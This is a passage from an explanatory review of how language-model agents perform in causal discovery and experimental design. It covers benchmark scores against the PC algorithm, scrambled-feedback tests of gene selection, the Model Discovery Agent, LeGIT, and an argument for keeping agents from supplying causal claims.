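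Interventions tripled the F1 score of the PC procedure. Sonnet's score was lower with interventions than without, overall and at five of the six levels. With so few systems, the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Sonnet learned anything from its experiments. GPT-5.4 scored about the same as random graphs with or without interventions.

Deb and colleagues describe the PC procedure as drawing few arrows and usually being right about them, and the language models as drawing more arrows and usually being wrong. Sonnet found almost as many of the true arrows as the PC procedure did, but about two thirds of the arrows Sonnet drew were false.

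Empty graphs may inflate the precision figures, though. In these systems, an arrow drawn at random is right about 29% of the time, so the random graphs' precision of 35% makes sense only if the benchmark counts an empty graph as perfectly precise. If it does, much of PC's 82.6% without interventions comes from graphs in which it drew no arrows. The Hamming distances don't have this problem, and they make the language models look worse. The true graphs have 6.8 arrows on average, so an agent that always submitted an empty graph would have an average distance of 6.8, which is better than either model in the table.

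### Random guesses on dense graphs

Random graphs score as high as 23.6% because the true graphs are dense. At three of the six levels, the system has five variables and six arrows, so six of the ten pairs of variables are connected. An arrow drawn at random joins a connected pair with probability 0.6 and points the right way half the time, so it is right with probability 0.3. A random graph with five arrows gets 1.5 of them right on average, for an F1 of roughly 2 × 1.5 / (5 + 6) = 0.27. If the true graph had three arrows, a random graph with five arrows would get only 0.75 right on average, for an F1 of about 0.19.

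When Deb and colleagues scored random graphs on sparser systems, the average score fell to 16.9%. They plan to make the next version of the benchmark sparser, so that a weak agent is easier to distinguish from random guessing.

### How far the result carries

The comparison favors PC. All of PC's assumptions hold by construction, and the program that generates the systems discards any in which effects nearly cancel. The variable names are meaningless, so a language model can't use knowledge from its training data. The models also had to work out correlations from columns of numbers. In separate runs, they could call tools for correlations and independence tests. They then ran more tests and fewer interventions, and their F1 scores fell to 28.0% for Sonnet and 18.8% for GPT-5.4.

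The procedure does badly when data are scarce. At the hardest level, it compares the mean of 15 observations with the mean of 10 measurements taken after the intervention. The standard error of that difference is at least 0.5, the same size as the threshold, so a variable the intervention doesn't affect will seem to have moved at least 31% of the time. At this level, the procedure scored 15.2%, random graphs scored 20.7%, and Sonnet scored 31.9%.

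At the easiest level, which has the most observations and the least noise, the procedure scored 65.1%. Sonnet scored 29.4%, against 28.2% for random graphs. Eight systems per level are too few to draw strong conclusions from any single score, and Deb and colleagues tested only two models, both since superseded, with one prompt design each. But a score that doesn't improve with better data suggests that the agent may hardly be using the data.

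### Scrambled feedback

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had already checked for this by giving agents false results. In their main task, the agent tries to find as many "hits" as possible, meaning genes that strongly affect some behaviour of a cell, such as how much of an immune signalling protein it makes. In each of five rounds, the agent chooses 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then sees their measured effects.

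In the control runs, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the genes, so the feedback looked normal but no longer indicated which genes mattered. The table shows the average number of hits over five datasets.

| Language model | True feedback | Scrambled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Choosing genes at random would produce about 30 hits. Claude found many more, but it did equally well when given false results, so its advantage must have come from prior knowledge about genes. The two small models had less of this knowledge and learned no more from the results than Claude did.

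The test shows only that feedback didn't improve the results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes the finding as agents selecting the same experiments whatever the feedback, but a count of hits can't establish that, because an agent might have changed its choices in response to the feedback without choosing any better.

Gupta and colleagues also report that classical methods consistently beat the language models. On the gene data, the better of two classical methods on each dataset beat the two small models in nine of ten comparisons. A Gaussian process, which predicts each gene's effect from those of similar genes, found 148 hits on one dataset but only 22 to 30 on the other four. Its average of 50 is close to Claude's. The Gaussian process learned well from feedback and Claude ignored it, yet their average results were similar, which is a good reason to try combining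 the two approaches. Gupta and colleagues propose a combination in which the language model picks a few promising genes and a program fills the rest of the batch with similar ones. They report that it matched or beat the classical methods.

Newer language models do use feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) hid which of the earlier genes were hits, and every language model tested did worse. However, a network trained specifically to choose genes from earlier results still did better than the language models. It did poorly without feedback and well with it, the opposite of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

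### The Model Discovery Agent

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, divides the work so that nothing depends on a language model's ability to learn from results. The language model proposes possible mechanisms as equations with unknown constants. Ordinary numerical programs do everything else:

1. They fit each candidate's constants to the data and give the candidate a weight.
2. They find the experiment whose outcome the candidates disagree about most, run it and update the weights.
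3. If even the best candidate fits poorly, they ask the language model for more, usually showing it where the current ones go wrong.

In the chemistry version, a candidate's weight is proportional to

S^(−N/2) × N^(−c/2),

where S is the sum of its squared errors, N is the number of measurements and c is the number of constants it had to fit. With 15 measurements, an extra constant cuts the weight to about a quarter, while halving the squared error multiplies it by about 180. A more complicated equation therefore has to earn its place by fitting better.

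The rule for choosing experiments approximates the expected information gain. For each possible experiment a, the program calculates

V(a) = Σ p(m) · (μₘ(a) − μ̄(a))², summing over the candidates m,

where p(m) is a candidate's weight, μₘ(a) is the outcome it predicts and μ̄(a) is the weighted average prediction. If the three graphs on X, Y and Z are equally likely, adding up the disagreement over the two variables left free gives 0.79 for setting Y to 2, 0.71 for setting X to 2 and 0.36 for setting Z to 2. The rule picks Y, the one experiment that separates all three graphs. It also prefers X to Z, although with unlimited measurements those two would be equally informative, because X has larger effects and larger differences are easier to detect in a small sample.

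Murphy tested the system mainly in three simulated domains.

| Domain | What the system has to learn | Experiments given | Experiments chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme chemistry | How seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity, determine the rate of a reaction | 3 | 22 |
| Type 1 diabetes | How a patient's glucose responds to meals and insulin | 2 | 4 |
| Neurons | What unusual mechanism a cell has, from its response to electric currents | 2 | 8 |

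The chemistry domain has 57 hidden laws, and a run passes if the submitted law accurately predicts the reaction rate under new conditions. The Model Discovery Agent passed 74.9% of runs with 20 experiments and 78.4% with 25. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that combines a language model with an automated search for equations, passed 15.8% in both cases. Even when LLM-AutoSciLab returned a usable law, its squared error with 25 experiments was more than a hundred times that of the Model Discovery Agent. Murphy had already corrected a fault in how LLM-AutoSciLab selected equations, which reduced its error about ninefold. But its designers had tested it with more experiments, so it was likely to do worse in a comparison that allowed so few.

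Two further comparisons show that both the language model's proposals and the choice of experiments contributed to the savings. One version of the system was restricted to the nine hidden laws that are textbook cases and used no language model. With 15 experiments, letting the language model add candidates raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points. On a smaller set of 12 laws, also with 15 experiments, choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random cut the error by about two thirds (95% interval 30% to 87%).

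Choosing experiments carefully doesn't always improve the results. In another simulated task, random choices did just as well at locating the sources of a signal from measurements at different points.

Murphy also asked the language model to predict new outcomes directly from the data, without equations. The model did worse than the full system in all three domains. In chemistry, it predicted slightly better from experiments it had chosen than from those the program had chosen, much as GPT-4o learned more from its own queries about black boxes.

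The numerical part can fail too. The simulated neurons behave partly at random because each has a limited number of ion channels, which open and close by chance. In one demonstration with few channels, a program that ignored this randomness assigned high confidence to the wrong mechanism, while one that modelled it chose correctly. The weights also compare only the candidates in the pool. After six episodes with one simulated patient, a single model had a weight of 99.8%, which shows only that it was far better than the other models that had been proposed.

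These results don't show that the system would do well on the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*. In the chemistry domain, the experimenter sets all seven inputs, so the causes and the effect are known in advance, and nothing can confound their relationship. Only the form of the equation is unknown. Murphy also scores predictions rather than mechanisms, and points out that different mechanisms can make similar predictions about interventions. In one of the paper's examples, the law that passed the test contained three factors that the true law does not.

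### Suggesting where to intervene

A language model can also help search for the whole graph. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* that programs that choose interventions numerically rely on the current estimate of the graph, which is very unreliable at first. On a test network about car insurance, one such program began by intervening on variables that influence few others.

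LeGIT gives a language model a description of each variable and asks it to name the likely root causes. LeGIT intervenes on those variables first, then asks the model about variables that are still unconnected in the estimated graph. After LeGIT repeats the interventions from both of the model's answers, the numerical program chooses the remaining interventions in the budget.

A good guess about the source can reduce the number of experiments needed. In the earlier row of nine variables, setting the true source identified the whole graph in one experiment, but setting an end of the row that was not the source left eight candidate graphs. The method is worth using only if the language model often guesses correctly.

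Li and colleagues report that LeGIT improved on existing methods across four test networks and beat a human baseline. The networks are public and researchers have used them for years, so the language model's training data may have included the graphs it was helping to find. A laboratory studying something new would probably get less help. Even there, a bad suggestion would waste an experiment but would not directly add a false arrow to the graph, because a separate algorithm infers the graph from the measurements.

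### Whether agents may supply causal claims

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter separation in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*: an agent should never supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities or constraints to a causal discovery algorithm. Their co-authors include Peter Spirtes, who co-invented PC, and Kun Zhang, who also worked on LeGIT.

They argue that when a language model helps search for a causal graph, nobody can tell afterward where the graph's conclusions came from. An arrow from one gene to another might reflect the dataset, a common belief in the scientific literature, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the model made up. Small decisions can also obscure the source of a conclusion, as when an agent quietly drops a variable or lowers a threshold until an expected hidden cause appears.

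In causal-learn+, an online platform by Zheng and colleagues, agents look for problems in the data, explain what each algorithm assumes, run the algorithm the user selects and help interpret the output. Background knowledge can become a constraint only if the user or an expert explicitly approves it. Their example is a personality questionnaire with 50 questions and nearly 20,000 respondents. An agent may remark that a group of answers resembles conscientiousness, but it may not label the hidden variable as conscientiousness or adjust the analysis to produce the expected five traits.

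This argument doesn't require language models to be wrong often. Zheng and colleagues don't show that keeping agents out makes graphs more accurate, and they couldn't have shown it with the questionnaire, because nobody knows its true graph. An expert's beliefs may come from the same literature as the language model's, but the expert's constraint is recorded as an assumption, so a reader who doubts it can remove it and run the algorithm again.

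The three proposals make different assumptions about what a language model knows.

| Proposal | What the language model supplies | What this assumes about its knowledge | If the knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The first variables to set | It can often pick out influential variables from their descriptions | Some experiments are wasted |
| Murphy | Candidate mechanisms | At least one of many proposals will be close to the truth | The best candidate is still wrong, though a poor fit may prompt new ones |
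| Zheng and colleagues | Explanations and suggestions for the user | It is useful background but never evidence | A user may still approve a bad suggestion |

The danger of letting a language model propose mechanisms depends largely on whether anyone will run an experiment afterwards. Suppose it proposes X → Y → Z, because the literature usually discusses the variables in that order, and omits the true graph, X ← Y → Z. Observational data fit both graphs equally well, so the program could not detect the mistake and would report an opinion from the literature as a discovery. An experiment that set Y would expose the mistake, because X would change. Zheng and colleagues write about observational data, where their rule is most needed. LeGIT and the Model Discovery Agent both run experiments, and LeGIT arguably doesn't break the rule, since suggesting which variable to set is not a claim about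 what causes what.

Experiments don't remove the problem completely. In the neuron tests, the language model also proposes a range for each unknown constant, and it may do so after seeing data. Murphy acknowledges that a narrow range around the values that already fit can make a candidate look better supported than it is. The language model's judgment then affects the weights as well as the list of candidates, which is the kind of mixing that Zheng and colleagues object to. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges on physical grounds before seeing any outcomes, or judging new ranges only on later data.
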